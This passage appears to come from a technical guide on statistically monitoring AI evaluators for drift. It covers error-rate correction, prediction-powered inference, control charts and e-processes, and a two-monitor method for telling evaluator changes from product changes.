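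After drift, the corrected rate will be wrong if the shop keeps using the old values for sensitivity and specificity. Suppose 5% of answers are still bad, but specificity falls from 0.90 to 0.85. The evaluator now fails 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.15, or 18.75% of answers. With the old specificity, the corrected rate is (0.1875 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80, or about 11%, so the shop would think its chatbot's failures had more than doubled. With the new specificity, the formula gives 5% again. The closer sensitivity and specificity are to 0.5, the smaller the denominator becomes and the more the formula magnifies such errors.

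The corrected rate can also be less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. With 400 random labels and 5% of answers bad, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 3.7 points. If the shop ignored the evaluator and reported the share of the 400 that people rejected, the margin would be 2.1 points. By Lee and colleagues' formula, for an evaluator with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, correction is better than human labels alone only when the true failure rate is between about 17% and 83%. If both values are below about 0.85, it is never better. None of the seven evaluators they assessed with Chatbot Arena data fell in the range where correction is better, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

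Prediction-powered inference instead takes the evaluator's failure rate on the whole workload and adds the human failure rate minus the evaluator's on a labelled random sample. In the week when specificity slipped, the evaluator failed 18.75% of all answers. If people fail 20 of 400 sampled answers and the evaluator fails 75 of the same 400, the difference is −13.75 percentage points and the estimated failure rate is 5%. The method doesn't rely on stored error rates, which can go out of date.

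A refinement called PPI++ decides how much to rely on the evaluator:

estimate = human failure rate on the sample + *λ* × (evaluator's rate on the whole workload − evaluator's rate on the sample).

Setting *λ* = 1 gives the plain method, which would have a margin of about 3 points for the evaluator in the table. The best weight for that evaluator is about 0.32, which cuts the margin to about 1.8 points, slightly better than using the human labels alone. If the evaluator were useless, the best weight would be close to zero and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the human labels.

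Both versions need labels from the workload whose failure rate the shop wants to measure, not from a gold set split evenly between good and bad answers. On an evenly split set, the evaluator in the table wrongly passes as many answers as it wrongly fails, so the average gap is zero and the plain method would leave the reported 14% unchanged. The correction formula would still give 5%, provided the evaluator is as accurate on the gold set as on live answers. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction formula for this reason.

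### Error rates that depend on the product

That condition often fails. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when an evaluator's error rates on one model's answers are used to correct its verdicts on another's. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. When Mistral Large was the evaluator and its verdicts on both models were corrected with shared error rates, the estimate put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen, and the confidence interval excluded any result in Gemma's favour.

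Fiedler recommends checking Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, separately for each product. In the biology comparison, *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, a clear warning that the evaluator could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ with separate labels for each product correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 15 points, and its interval missed the true difference.

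Correcting with shared error rates can mislead even when *J* does not differ clearly between two products. On maths questions, the two products were almost equally accurate and the difference in *J* between them was within its margin of error, but the correction with shared rates still gave Qwen a clear lead. A shop that replaces its chatbot should therefore label some of the new chatbot's answers before applying any correction, even if every anchor grade is unchanged.

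Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, offer a way to look for such differences with a single statistical model. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. In its simplest useful form, the model gives each grading an underlying score:

score = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × grader + *β*₂ × product + *β*₃ × grader × product.

When one evaluator is compared with one person on two products, the grader is coded +1 for the evaluator and −1 for the person, and the products are also coded +1 and −1. The model then estimates the cut-points that turn the underlying score into the grades on the form. A negative *β*₁ means the evaluator is generally stricter than the person, and *β*₂ measures how much better one product is than the other. If *β*₃ differs from zero, the evaluator favours one product more than the person does, which is the situation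 in which Fiedler's shared correction went wrong.

The model can also include terms for individual graders, individual items and answer length. A term that combines grader and item shows whether an evaluator consistently differs from people on particular items. Kappa cannot distinguish such a pattern from random noise. Dubois and colleagues also use the fitted model to simulate new grades, which gives a range of uncertainty for agreement measures such as Krippendorff's alpha. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a shorter account of the work, points out that the Bayesian version gives a range of plausible values for each effect, which helps when data are scarce or noisy.

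All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover effects built into the data, but not how it performs on a real evaluator. The shop could add the date as another term to see whether the gap between the evaluator and people changes over time. If the gap widens, the shop would still have to look at the linked items to find out which of the two had changed, and those items can mislead.

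### The trap in rescored samples

Suppose people grade answers 1 or 2, and a third of the answers get a 1. People are not perfectly consistent, so when a second person regrades the answers, 20% of the 1s become 2s and 10% of the 2s become 1s. The average grade stays the same, because a third of 20% equals two-thirds of 10%.

Now suppose the shop picks linked items half from the 1s and half from the 2s, to have plenty of each. When the same graders, with the same habits, regrade them, the average rises by 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. On 400 items, a paired *t*-test would show a significant shift towards leniency, although nobody's standard has changed. The average rises because some answers got a 1 only because the grader was harsh or happened to read them unfavourably. Oversampling the 1s brings in more of these answers, and their scores tend to rise on regrading.

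Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, show how serious the problem is and how to avoid it by comparing grades only within each original grade. For answers that first got a 1, they compare the share that a second grader raised at the time with the share that today's panel raises. If both figures are 20%, there is no sign of drift among the 1s. If today's panel instead raises 30% of the 1s, and lowers 5% of the 2s where the earlier graders lowered 10%, it has become more lenient. The method then combines the differences into one overall test.

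A simulation tested this with 78,750 combinations of settings, each repeated 1,000 times. These varied the number of papers from 50 to 1,000, the number of possible grades from two to five, the mix of papers, and the size and kind of drift. When there was no drift, the ordinary paired test raised far too many false alarms on samples with equal numbers of each grade. Its false alarm rate was acceptable only when the sample had the same mix of grades as the original scoring. Comparisons within each grade gave false alarms about 2% of the time or less on average, whatever the mix.

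The best version, which weights each grade by how common it was originally, detected real changes 79% of the time on average. Detection was much weaker when there were 50 papers and the shift was small. The simulated grades were distributed more symmetrically than real grades often are.

A sample that copies the workload's mix of grades would avoid this problem, but it may include too few of the rarer grades to show what is going wrong with them. For this reason, NAEP selects half its rescored papers in proportion to the mix and half evenly across grades. Reweighting a sample that doesn't match the mix only partly solves the problem, because Donoghue and colleagues found that it restores the right average but doesn't guarantee that the usual significance tests are valid.

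Kappa also changes with the mix of grades in the sample, even when the scoring stays the same. McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova (2023), in *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring*, give an example in which 80% of papers originally got the higher grade and kappa was 0.50. With identical scoring, kappa is 0.41 if 90% of the rescored sample originally got the higher grade, and 0.525 if 70% did. The odds ratio does not depend on this mix and is 13.5 in all three cases. It is the odds of a high second grade among papers that first got a high one, divided by the same odds among papers that first got a low one. McClellan and colleagues say it is unclear how best to apply the odds ratio to scales with more than two grades.

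The remedy depends on having two independent grades from the first occasion, which is another reason for the shop to keep individual grades as well as the settled gold grade. The shop should compare a new grader's verdicts with those of earlier individual graders, because a consensus reached after discussion is less noisy than any one person's opinion. The trap also applies to automated graders. If the shop chooses anchors by the evaluator's old verdicts, it should have the evaluator grade them twice at the start and use the second set for comparison.

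### When the human standard changes

People's grading standards change over time. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises research published in 2019, in which essay scorers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect on pupils' results was less than one point on scales that spanned more than 400. That is reassuring for that programme, but a shop with a handful of graders and a changing returns policy may not see the same stability.

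When the linked items show a shift, the shop has to find out why before it changes any grades. It can ask the new graders to explain a sample of their differing verdicts. If they have misread the rubric, they need retraining, and the shop should discard or redo their recent labels. If the policy has changed, the new verdicts are right and the old gold grades are out of date. Sometimes neither is true, and the graders have come to expect more, for instance because customers now complain about answers without a delivery date. Whoever is responsible for the policy should then decide whether that expectation belongs in the rubric.

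The shop should regrade anchor items as soon as a policy change affects them, and only those items. It should also have people regrade a random portion of the rest on a fixed schedule, perhaps once a year, to catch changes that nobody announced. In both cases the graders should work without seeing the old grades. (A grade that was wrong from the beginning also needs correcting, but it isn't evidence of drift.)

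The shop should keep the new grades alongside the old ones. If each panel's grades replaced the last panel's, a standard that slipped a little every quarter would always look close to the previous one. With both sets, the shop can compare the evaluator with today's standard and with the standard of two years ago.

A team should not recalibrate its human graders and its evaluator to each other at the same time. Suppose agreement between them falls from 92% to 87%. The team retrains its graders on the evaluator's rationales and, in the same month, rewrites the evaluator's instructions to fit the graders' latest labels. Agreement will probably recover, but the team will have lost its fixed reference for detecting drift. Both the graders and the evaluator may now accept curt answers that the policy says to reject, and their high agreement would make the problem harder to notice.

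It is safer to settle the human standard first, using the linked items and the written policy, and freeze the resulting labels before adjusting the evaluator. As with the gold set, the shop should then test the evaluator on labels it didn't use for the adjustment. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a case in which tuning fitted an evaluator to the ten human-labelled cases being used rather than to human judgment in general. If the shop checks the test result after every small edit and keeps the best version, it is tuning on the test labels too and will need new ones.

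## Statistical alarms for repeated checks

The sample sizes for the gold set assume a single planned test. A team that grades anchors all year tests its evaluator every week or every day, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed, 20 independent checks at the 5% level have a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of producing at least one false alarm. Checks on a rolling window share most of their data, so false alarms build up more slowly, but a rolling test in *Who Drifted* still raised them on 75% of the drift-free streams in one dataset.

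The shop could make each weekly check stricter. A significance level of 0.1% would keep the chance of a false alarm over a year of 52 checks to about 5%. But each check would still leave out the evidence from earlier weeks, and the chance of a false alarm would keep growing after the first year. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes an alternative that treats monitoring as one continuing procedure. The operator chooses a limit that controls false alarms while nothing has changed, updates a statistic after every observation, and raises an alarm the first time the statistic passes the limit.

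The three alarms below all monitor an evaluator that grades 90% of anchors correctly. Each week the shop has it grade 100 anchors drawn at random from a large set.

### The Shewhart chart

For the shop, a Shewhart chart plots the evaluator's weekly accuracy on the 100 anchors between two fixed limits. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the version for proportions, which puts the limits three standard errors either side of the expected value. The lower limit is

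0.90 − 3 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 100) = 0.81.

The 90% can be estimated from an initial run of data, which suits a team still learning how its evaluator behaves, or it can be a standard chosen in advance, which suits routine monitoring.

The chart raises an alarm in any week when measured accuracy falls below 81%. An unchanged evaluator triggers a false alarm in about 0.2% of weeks, or roughly once in ten years. If the evaluator's true accuracy falls to 80%, the chart has a 54% chance of raising an alarm each week, so the alarm usually comes within two weeks.

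The chart is poor at detecting smaller changes. If accuracy falls to 85%, the chance of an alarm is only about 11% a week. The average wait is more than nine weeks, and about a quarter of such falls would still be undetected after twelve weeks. The shop could pool four weeks of anchors, which raises the lower limit to 85.5%, but it would then wait a month for every result. The chart misses small changes because it judges each week's result separately. Six weeks in a row at 84% would not set off the alarm, even though together they would be strong evidence of a change.

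### The cumulative sum chart

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations instead. The shop expects 10 errors a week and wants to detect a rise to 15. It takes the midpoint, 12.5, as a reference value and carries forward any excess over it:

*C* = max(0, previous *C* + errors this week − 12.5).

A good week reduces the sum, but never below zero, so a long spell of good grading can't build up credit that would hide a later decline. The shop raises an alarm when *C* reaches a threshold, here 10. In this series, the evaluator gets worse at the start of week 5:

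| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 100 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 9 | 16 | 14 | 17 | 15 |
| *C* | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 5 | 9.5 | 12 |

The alarm comes in week 8. A Shewhart chart would not have raised one at any point, because no week had the 20 errors it needs. The sum was last at zero in week 4, which suggests that the drift began after that.

The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and delay. At 10, an unchanged evaluator sets off the alarm about once in 12 years, and the chart takes about five weeks on average to detect a fall to 85%. At 5, the delay drops to about three weeks, but a false alarm comes about once a year. According to *XCHART Statement*, documentation from the statistical software company SAS, CUSUM charts are more efficient than Shewhart charts for shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. Five extra errors here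 are a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations, which is within that range.

The shop has to decide in advance what size of change to look for, and it needs a second sum to detect changes in the other direction. It should also be careful with published tables of thresholds, because many assume normally distributed measurements. Counts of rare errors reach high values more often than a normal distribution predicts, so the time between false alarms on this chart would be about half as long as those tables indicate.

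The same chart can track fresh human labels. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) propose using the chart to track how often clinicians disagree with an evaluator on audited cases. They favour the risk-adjusted version developed for surgeons' results, which measures departures from expected performance. The shop would then expect more disagreement on a muddled refund dispute than on a simple delivery question, so a week of hard cases would not look like drift. They have not tested the method on an evaluator.

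### The e-process

A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough, but an e-process can limit the chance of ever raising one, however often the team checks it.

The shop starts a running total at 1. After each anchor, it doubles the total if the evaluator made an error and multiplies it by 8/9 if the grade was correct. It raises an alarm if the total ever reaches 20. With the error rate still at 10%, the expected factor is

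0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 8/9 = 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.

The total is like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. If a gambler who always stopped at $20 got there more than 5% of the time, they would end with more than $1 on average, which is impossible with fair bets. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1/20. This limit covers all the checks together, so the shop can check the total after every anchor, stop early or add extra anchors on a bad day without raising the false-alarm rate.

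If the error rate doubles to 20%, the total tends to grow. The average change in its natural logarithm is

0.20 × ln 2 + 0.80 × ln(8/9) = 0.0444

per anchor, and ln 20 is 3.00, so the alarm comes after roughly 67 anchors on average. (The true figure is slightly higher, because the total usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.)

The factors 2 and 8/9 come from a choice about how much to bet. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed a general method of this kind for any measurement with known upper and lower limits. For the shop's errors, each factor can be written as

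1 + *λ* × (*x* − 0.10),

where *x* is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct grade, and *λ* is the size of the bet. Setting *λ* to 10/9 gives 2 and 8/9. A *λ* of 10 would multiply the total by 10 after an error, but a single correct grade would reduce it to zero for good.

*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) emphasises that performance depends mainly on how the bets are chosen. The factors above are best for detecting an error rate of 20%. If the rate rises only to 15%, the same bets need about 780 anchors to raise the alarm, while smaller bets, with factors of 1.5 and 17/18, need about 245.

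The shop rarely knows the size of a change in advance, but it can split its starting dollar between the two strategies and watch the combined total. It then needs at most about 300 anchors for a rise to 15% and about 83 for a rise to 20%, so not knowing the size adds few anchors. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes the same use of mixtures for changes of unknown size. *Who Drifted* instead adjusts each bet using the average and spread of the earlier gaps between the evaluator and the human labels. To be fair, the bet on each anchor must depend only on earlier gradings.

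### A change that comes late

The figure of 67 anchors applies only if the evaluator changes on the day monitoring starts. While the evaluator works normally, the total shrinks, because the occasional doubling doesn't make up for all the multiplications by 8/9. After ten normal weeks, the total will typically be around 10⁻¹⁶. If the error rate then doubles, the alarm will take about 900 anchors to go off instead of 67.

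Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a fresh e-process at every observation and adding them all together. The shop doesn't have to store each one, since the sum follows a simple rule:

new total = factor × (previous total + 1).

The extra 1 is a new dollar staked before each anchor, so some of the money at stake is always new. The guarantee is weaker because these new dollars eventually lead to a false alarm. With a threshold of 5,200, the average time to a false alarm is at least 5,200 anchors, or a year at 100 a week. The alarm still detects a doubled error rate within about 200 anchors on average, whenever the change occurs.

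A CUSUM chart has almost the same form, but it multiplies the factor by the larger of the previous total and 1, instead of by their sum. With the same threshold, the version that uses the sum never raises an alarm later than the CUSUM version. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum version when the operator can't work out a tighter threshold for CUSUM from a good record of normal behaviour.

A team can keep a 5% false-alarm limit for the whole life of the monitor by giving later starts smaller and smaller stakes, with all the stakes adding up to no more than $1. The delay in detecting a change then grows, but only with the logarithm of the time elapsed before the change.

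These methods also work on grades that aren't simply right or wrong. Shin and colleagues applied theirs to the winning and losing margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average had been −1 or worse. With a threshold of 1,000 games, the alarm detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. An operator could monitor the gap between an evaluator's 1-to-5 ratings and the gold grades in the same way.

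### Gradings that depend on each other

Reynolds, a statistician at Virginia Tech, notes that charts for proportions usually assume independent items with the same chance of a defect. Anchors that share a prompt, a server or a source text can violate this assumption. If the 100 anchors come in groups of ten, and errors within each group have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error of weekly accuracy rises from 3 points to 5. The Shewhart limit of 81% would then give a false alarm in about 3% of weeks instead of 0.2%. Spreading the anchors across prompts and sessions helps, and so does setting limits from the variation in past weekly results instead of the formula.

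Regrading the same 100 anchors every week has the opposite effect. A nearly deterministic evaluator makes the same ten mistakes each time, so five new errors would clearly indicate a change, but a chart with a limit of 81% would not flag them. For a fixed set, the shop should therefore chart changed verdicts instead of accuracy.

An e-process requires the expected error rate on the next anchor, given everything seen so far, to be no higher than the baseline, but the gradings don't have to be independent. *Who Drifted* meets this condition by drawing every anchor at random from the whole set. The seeding schedule suggested earlier doesn't meet it, because it works through a shuffled set of 200 anchors before repeating any. If only 5 of the evaluator's 20 usual mistakes are in the first half of the set, the other 15 are in the second half. The expected error rate there is then 15%, and the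 average factor is about 1.06 instead of 1. Updating the baseline as anchors are used up fixes this, and Waudby-Smith and Ramdas extend their method to sampling without replacement.

### A baseline from too few gradings

All three alarms treat the 10% error rate as known. If the shop estimated it from 100 gradings, the standard error is 3 percentage points, and the true rate could easily be 13%. At 13%, the e-process has a more than 30% chance of eventually reaching 20, even if the evaluator never changes. If the true rate is above about 14.5%, the e-process tends to grow, and it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

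*Who Drifted* takes its baseline from the evaluator's scores on the whole anchor set and draws later samples from that same set, so the baseline has no sampling error. If the evaluator is noisy, the baseline is still somewhat uncertain, which is another reason to grade the set several times at the start.

Another approach accounts for uncertainty in the error rates when deciding whether to raise an alarm. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, calculate an upper bound on the original error rate and a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began. They raise an alarm only when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. They split the permitted chance of a false alarm between the two bounds, allowing 5 percentage points for the original rate and 20 for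 the average since monitoring began in their experiments. The total of 25% is much looser than the 5% used here.

A small baseline sample makes this alarm slow. With 100 gradings and 10 errors, a simple bound of the kind Zhang and colleagues describe puts the original error rate at up to 22%, so the alarm could not detect a doubling to 20%. With 2,000 gradings and the same share of errors, the bound is just under 13%. Zhang and colleagues use a tighter bound based on betting.

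One method designed to monitor a product applies prediction-powered inference at every step to a few human labels and many labels from an AI evaluator. In one test, it monitored a small model answering questions, with one human label and 15 evaluator labels at each step. The test used harder questions from step 200, and the average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using human labels alone. With a stronger evaluator, GPT-4.1, it came at about step 450.

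Much of the remaining delay comes from averaging over the whole history, which has the same weakness as an e-process that never restarts. If the error rate rises by 10 points after 1,000 stable steps and the tolerance is 5 points, the true average won't exceed the tolerance for another 1,000 steps.

### Many rubrics at once

An evaluator that grades five criteria can drift in either direction on any of them. If the shop runs ten e-processes, one for each criterion and direction, and raises an alarm when any of them reaches 20, the overall chance of a false alarm could be as high as 50%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% equally among the ten, which raises the threshold for each to 200. In general, for *R* criteria in two directions and an overall false-alarm chance of *α*, the threshold is 2*R*/*α*. *Who Drifted* uses this rule with five criteria and an *α* of 10%, which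 gives a threshold of 100.

Because the totals grow exponentially, raising the threshold from 20 to 200 less than doubles the wait for an alarm when the error rate has doubled, from about 67 anchors to about 119. The shop can do slightly better by averaging the ten totals and raising an alarm when the average reaches 20. The average of several e-processes is also an e-process, even if they are correlated. If any one total reaches 200, the average is at least 20, so this alarm is never later than Bonferroni's. The largest total then shows which criterion to examine first.

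Control charts need a correction too. Five Shewhart charts, each with a 0.2% false-alarm rate, produce about one false alarm every two years. Splitting each chart by six topics, with the same rate per chart, gives 30 charts and about three false alarms a year.

### Slow drift and a moving baseline

Some monitoring tools recalculate their limits from recent data so they don't raise an alarm over every harmless change. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, compared fixed and moving limits on simulated groups of AI agents. Fixed limits raised alarms when the agents were only learning from their surroundings, while moving limits missed an agent that turned hostile slowly enough. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

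Anchor items largely avoid the dilemma, because the evaluator has no legitimate reason to grade them differently unless someone has changed the rubric or the policy. If the evaluator's accuracy slips by half a point a month, it will lose 6 points in a year, but a comparison with the previous eight weeks will never show a drop of more than about a point. The shop should therefore keep the original baseline and replace it only after an approved and recorded change. Fresh human labels are harder to monitor against a fixed baseline, because the live workload does change.

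### Setting the threshold from costs

SAS lists three ways to design a CUSUM chart: from the average time to an alarm, from the chances of each kind of error, or from costs. Costs are the most useful starting point for a shop, because they determine how long a delay and how many false alarms it can afford. In simple terms,

yearly cost = false alarms per year × cost of each + real changes per year × weeks of delay × cost per week.

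Suppose a false alarm costs $1,000 in staff time, and the evaluator's accuracy falls to 85% twice a year. If a week of undetected drift costs $500, a CUSUM threshold of 5 costs $4,000 a year, with $1,000 for one false alarm and $3,000 for two drifts that each go undetected for three weeks. A threshold of 10 costs about $5,100, mostly because of the longer delay. If a week of drift costs only $100, the higher threshold is better, at about $1,100 a year instead of $1,600. An evaluator that blocks dangerous medical advice should have a more sensitive alarm than one that rates a chatbot's tone.

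The shop will have to guess some of these costs and how often its evaluator will change. But doing the calculation requires it to state those guesses, which stay hidden if it uses a 5% level out of habit.

The threshold from Ville's inequality is often conservative, and a lower one may give the same false-alarm rate in practice. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a method that instead sets the threshold from a sample of normal behaviour, which can make the alarm considerably more powerful. The false-alarm guarantee then holds only with high probability, because an unrepresentative sample may push the real rate above the target.

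### After an alarm

The shop should begin by collecting more evidence. At the price in *Who Drifted*, 200 extra anchor gradings cost about 31 cents. Over those gradings, the running total will typically grow several thousandfold if the error rate has doubled, or shrink to less than a thousandth of its value if nothing has changed. The extra gradings can miss a fault that has already ended, so a drop in the total doesn't justify deleting the alarm from the record.

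Meanwhile, the shop should hold any release that depends on the evaluator's scores and mark the affected scores as doubtful. In the CUSUM example, those are the scores from week 5 onwards. The live answers from that period may need regrading once the shop has a trustworthy evaluator.

Xie lists recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review and suspension of a feature as possible responses. The right one depends on the evaluator's role. If the evaluator only fills in a weekly report, the shop can suspend it for a few days with little harm. If it blocks unsafe answers or sends urgent cases to a person, suspending it may remove a safeguard, and Abou Mrad and colleagues advise verifying the fallback first. They also say that a report of serious harm, or the return of a known failure, should prompt a review just as a threshold crossing does. If a customer has been hurt, the shop should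 therefore start a review even if its running total is below 20.

After a repair, the shop should restart the alarm, and it also needs a new baseline if it has changed the evaluator. The international standard for CUSUM charts, summarised in iTeh Standards' *Control charts*, includes a "fast initial response" version for this situation, which starts the sum partway to the threshold. If the shop starts at 5 instead of 0 and the repair has failed, the alarm returns after about three weeks instead of five. If the repair has worked, the sum usually falls back to zero within a few weeks.

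## Telling a changed evaluator from a changed product

When an alarm on the shop's live scores goes off, somebody has to decide whether to look for a fault in the chatbot or the evaluator. *Who Drifted*, by Yitao Li, gives the fullest worked method for deciding. The method uses one alarm on the product, another on the anchors, and a rule for what to conclude when either goes off.

### Two monitors

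In Li's design, a cheap evaluator grades every live item and a strong one grades a sample (30% of the items in the main experiments). The product monitor combines both sets of grades using prediction-powered inference. It keeps a separate e-process (the running total of evidence described earlier) for each topic and criterion, and raises an alarm only when quality falls.

The strong evaluator also regrades one of the frozen, human-graded anchors after every fifth live item. With both grades on a scale from 0 to 1, each regrading gives

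gap = evaluator's score − human grade.

The evaluator's average gap over the whole anchor set, measured at the start, is the baseline. Li rescales the gap to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies a running total by

1 + *λ* × (baseline − gap)

after each regrading, where *λ* is the size of the bet. Suppose the rescaled baseline is 0.55 and *λ* is 1. If the evaluator gives 0.50 to an anchor that people graded 0.75, the gap is −0.25, or 0.375 after rescaling, and the total grows by a factor of 1.175. A run of such scores means that the evaluator has become stricter. A second total, with the subtraction reversed, grows when it becomes more lenient.

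On data with five criteria and six topics, an anchor total must reach 100 to raise an alarm, and a product total must reach 300. These thresholds limit each monitor's chance of ever raising a false alarm to 10%.

### Why only the evaluator can move the anchor gap

An anchor gap depends on the item, its human grade and the current evaluator. The item and grade are fixed, and the chatbot's new answers are not used in the calculation, so if the gaps shift by more than chance would explain, the evaluator has changed. When only the product changes, the chance of wrongly concluding that the evaluator has changed is therefore at most 10%, however long the monitor runs.

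NAEP uses the same reasoning when its scorers regrade pupils' answers from an earlier assessment. A second scorer also grades 5% of current answers in large state samples and 25% in smaller national ones, which shows how much scorers disagree when no time has passed.

Steady anchor scores don't prove that the evaluator is unchanged, because a change may be too small or too recent to show. A product alarm can also come from a stricter evaluator, which lowers live scores even when the product is no worse.

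### The verdict and the guard window

Li's rule returns one of three verdicts. Li calls the product the "system," and *W* is the guard window, a waiting period counted in live items.

| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither | "none" |
| Anchor alarm only | "judge" |
| Both, with the anchor alarm first or at most *W* items after the product alarm | "judge" |
| Product alarm, with no anchor alarm in the next *W* items | "system" |

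If *W* is 300 and the product alarm goes off at item 700, the verdict stays open until item 1,000. An anchor alarm at item 850 would make the verdict "judge". A wider window delays a correct "system" verdict. It doesn't raise the limit on false "judge" verdicts, because that limit depends only on the anchor threshold.

The window's value depends on how many anchors it contains. A window of 300 live items includes 60 regradings if the shop regrades one anchor for every five live items. It would include only three under the seeding schedule suggested earlier, with 100 known items among 10,000 gradings a day. To collect 60 on that schedule, the shop would need a window of 6,000 items, or about 14 hours.

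### A race between the two alarms

The rule needs a guard window because a stricter evaluator pushes both monitors towards an alarm. If the product monitor raises an alarm more than *W* items before the other, the verdict is "system" and the team looks for a fault that the chatbot doesn't have.

Li tested this by lowering the strong evaluator's scores by about 0.25, with a window of 50 items. With 200 anchors and one regrading for every five live items, the anchor alarm typically came 120 to 140 items after the change, and the rule wrongly returned "system" in none of 60 runs on one dataset and 5 of 60 on the other. With 50 anchors and one regrading for every twenty live items, the anchor alarm took more than 400 items, and the rule wrongly returned "system" in 48 and 58 of the 60 runs. An alarm went off in all of those runs, so a team that counted only detections would have missed the wrong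 results.

Making the product monitor more sensitive can make the verdicts less accurate. In another test on the first dataset, with one anchor in every five items, the share of evaluator changes that the rule misclassified as product changes rose from 3% to 33% as the strong evaluator graded more of the live items. The extra grades triggered the product alarm earlier but did not speed up the anchor alarm. A company that uses a more sensitive product monitor therefore has to regrade anchors more often or wait longer before it accepts a "system" verdict.

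### Results for two real changes

The experiments used two datasets of 1,498 items with human ratings. HelpSteer2 contains AI assistants' responses, rated on five criteria, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts, rated on four. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and any change occurred at item 300. Li ran each main condition 60 times. The strong evaluator was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the cheap one was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

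To test a real version change, Li replaced the strong evaluator with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a newer but smaller model. This is the slightly more lenient update mentioned earlier. The anchor monitor detected it in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR with the most anchors, but in only 7% of runs with the fewest. An intermediate setup, with 150 anchors and a regrading at every eighth position, detected it in 62% and 38% of runs.

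The rule never attributed this change to the product, but the test was easy because a more lenient evaluator raises the live scores, and the product monitor responds only to falls.

In a harder test, Li kept the same strong model but gave it a stricter prompt, telling it to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when torn between two. This lowered average scores by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR. Li ran 120 streams per dataset, half of which also contained a real fall in product quality. On HelpSteer2, the rule wrongly returned "system" in 29 of the 120 streams with a guard window of 50 items, 18 with a window of 150 and 10 with a window of 300. On TL;DR, the figures were 5, 1 and 0. With the 300-item window, the rule correctly returned "judge" in all the remaining streams on both datasets. It did better on TL;DR because the prompt lowered scores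 more there, so the anchor alarm came sooner.

When only the product got worse, the rule returned "system" in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. In most of the other 19 HelpSteer2 runs, it returned "none". The detection rate on HelpSteer2 varied greatly by criterion and was close to zero for complexity and verbosity, partly because the cheap evaluator's verbosity scores were only weakly related to the strong one's. For criteria like these, a verdict of "none" is weak evidence that a product is still good.

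Every run drew on the same stored scores, so success in 60 of 60 runs shows that the monitor reliably finds this one version change but is little evidence that it would find another. Both real changes also started from the same Gemini model. Li scored each item only once per evaluator, so an unchanged evaluator in the simulation repeated its old scores exactly, which few hosted models do.

### Three alarms on the same anchors

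Li ran two older alarms on the same anchor regradings. The first, a rolling *z*-test, compares the latest average with the baseline at the 5% level after every regrading. The second, the Page–Hinkley test, is closely related to the CUSUM chart and used a threshold set from 60 unchanged streams. Each cell gives HelpSteer2 first and TL;DR second.

| Alarm | False alarms on unchanged streams | Version change detected | Stricter prompt detected |
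|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |
| Rolling *z*-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |

(The e-process scores 97% here rather than 60 out of 60, probably because this comparison doesn't credit an alarm that came before the change.)

The *z*-test was the fastest of the three, but on HelpSteer2 it raised an alarm before the change in 16 of 60 runs. It is also a weak baseline because it doesn't correct for repeated checking. A stricter threshold would have reduced its false alarms, but Li didn't try one. Page–Hinkley is the fairer comparison, and the e-process matched or beat it on both false alarms and detection without needing unchanged streams to set its threshold.

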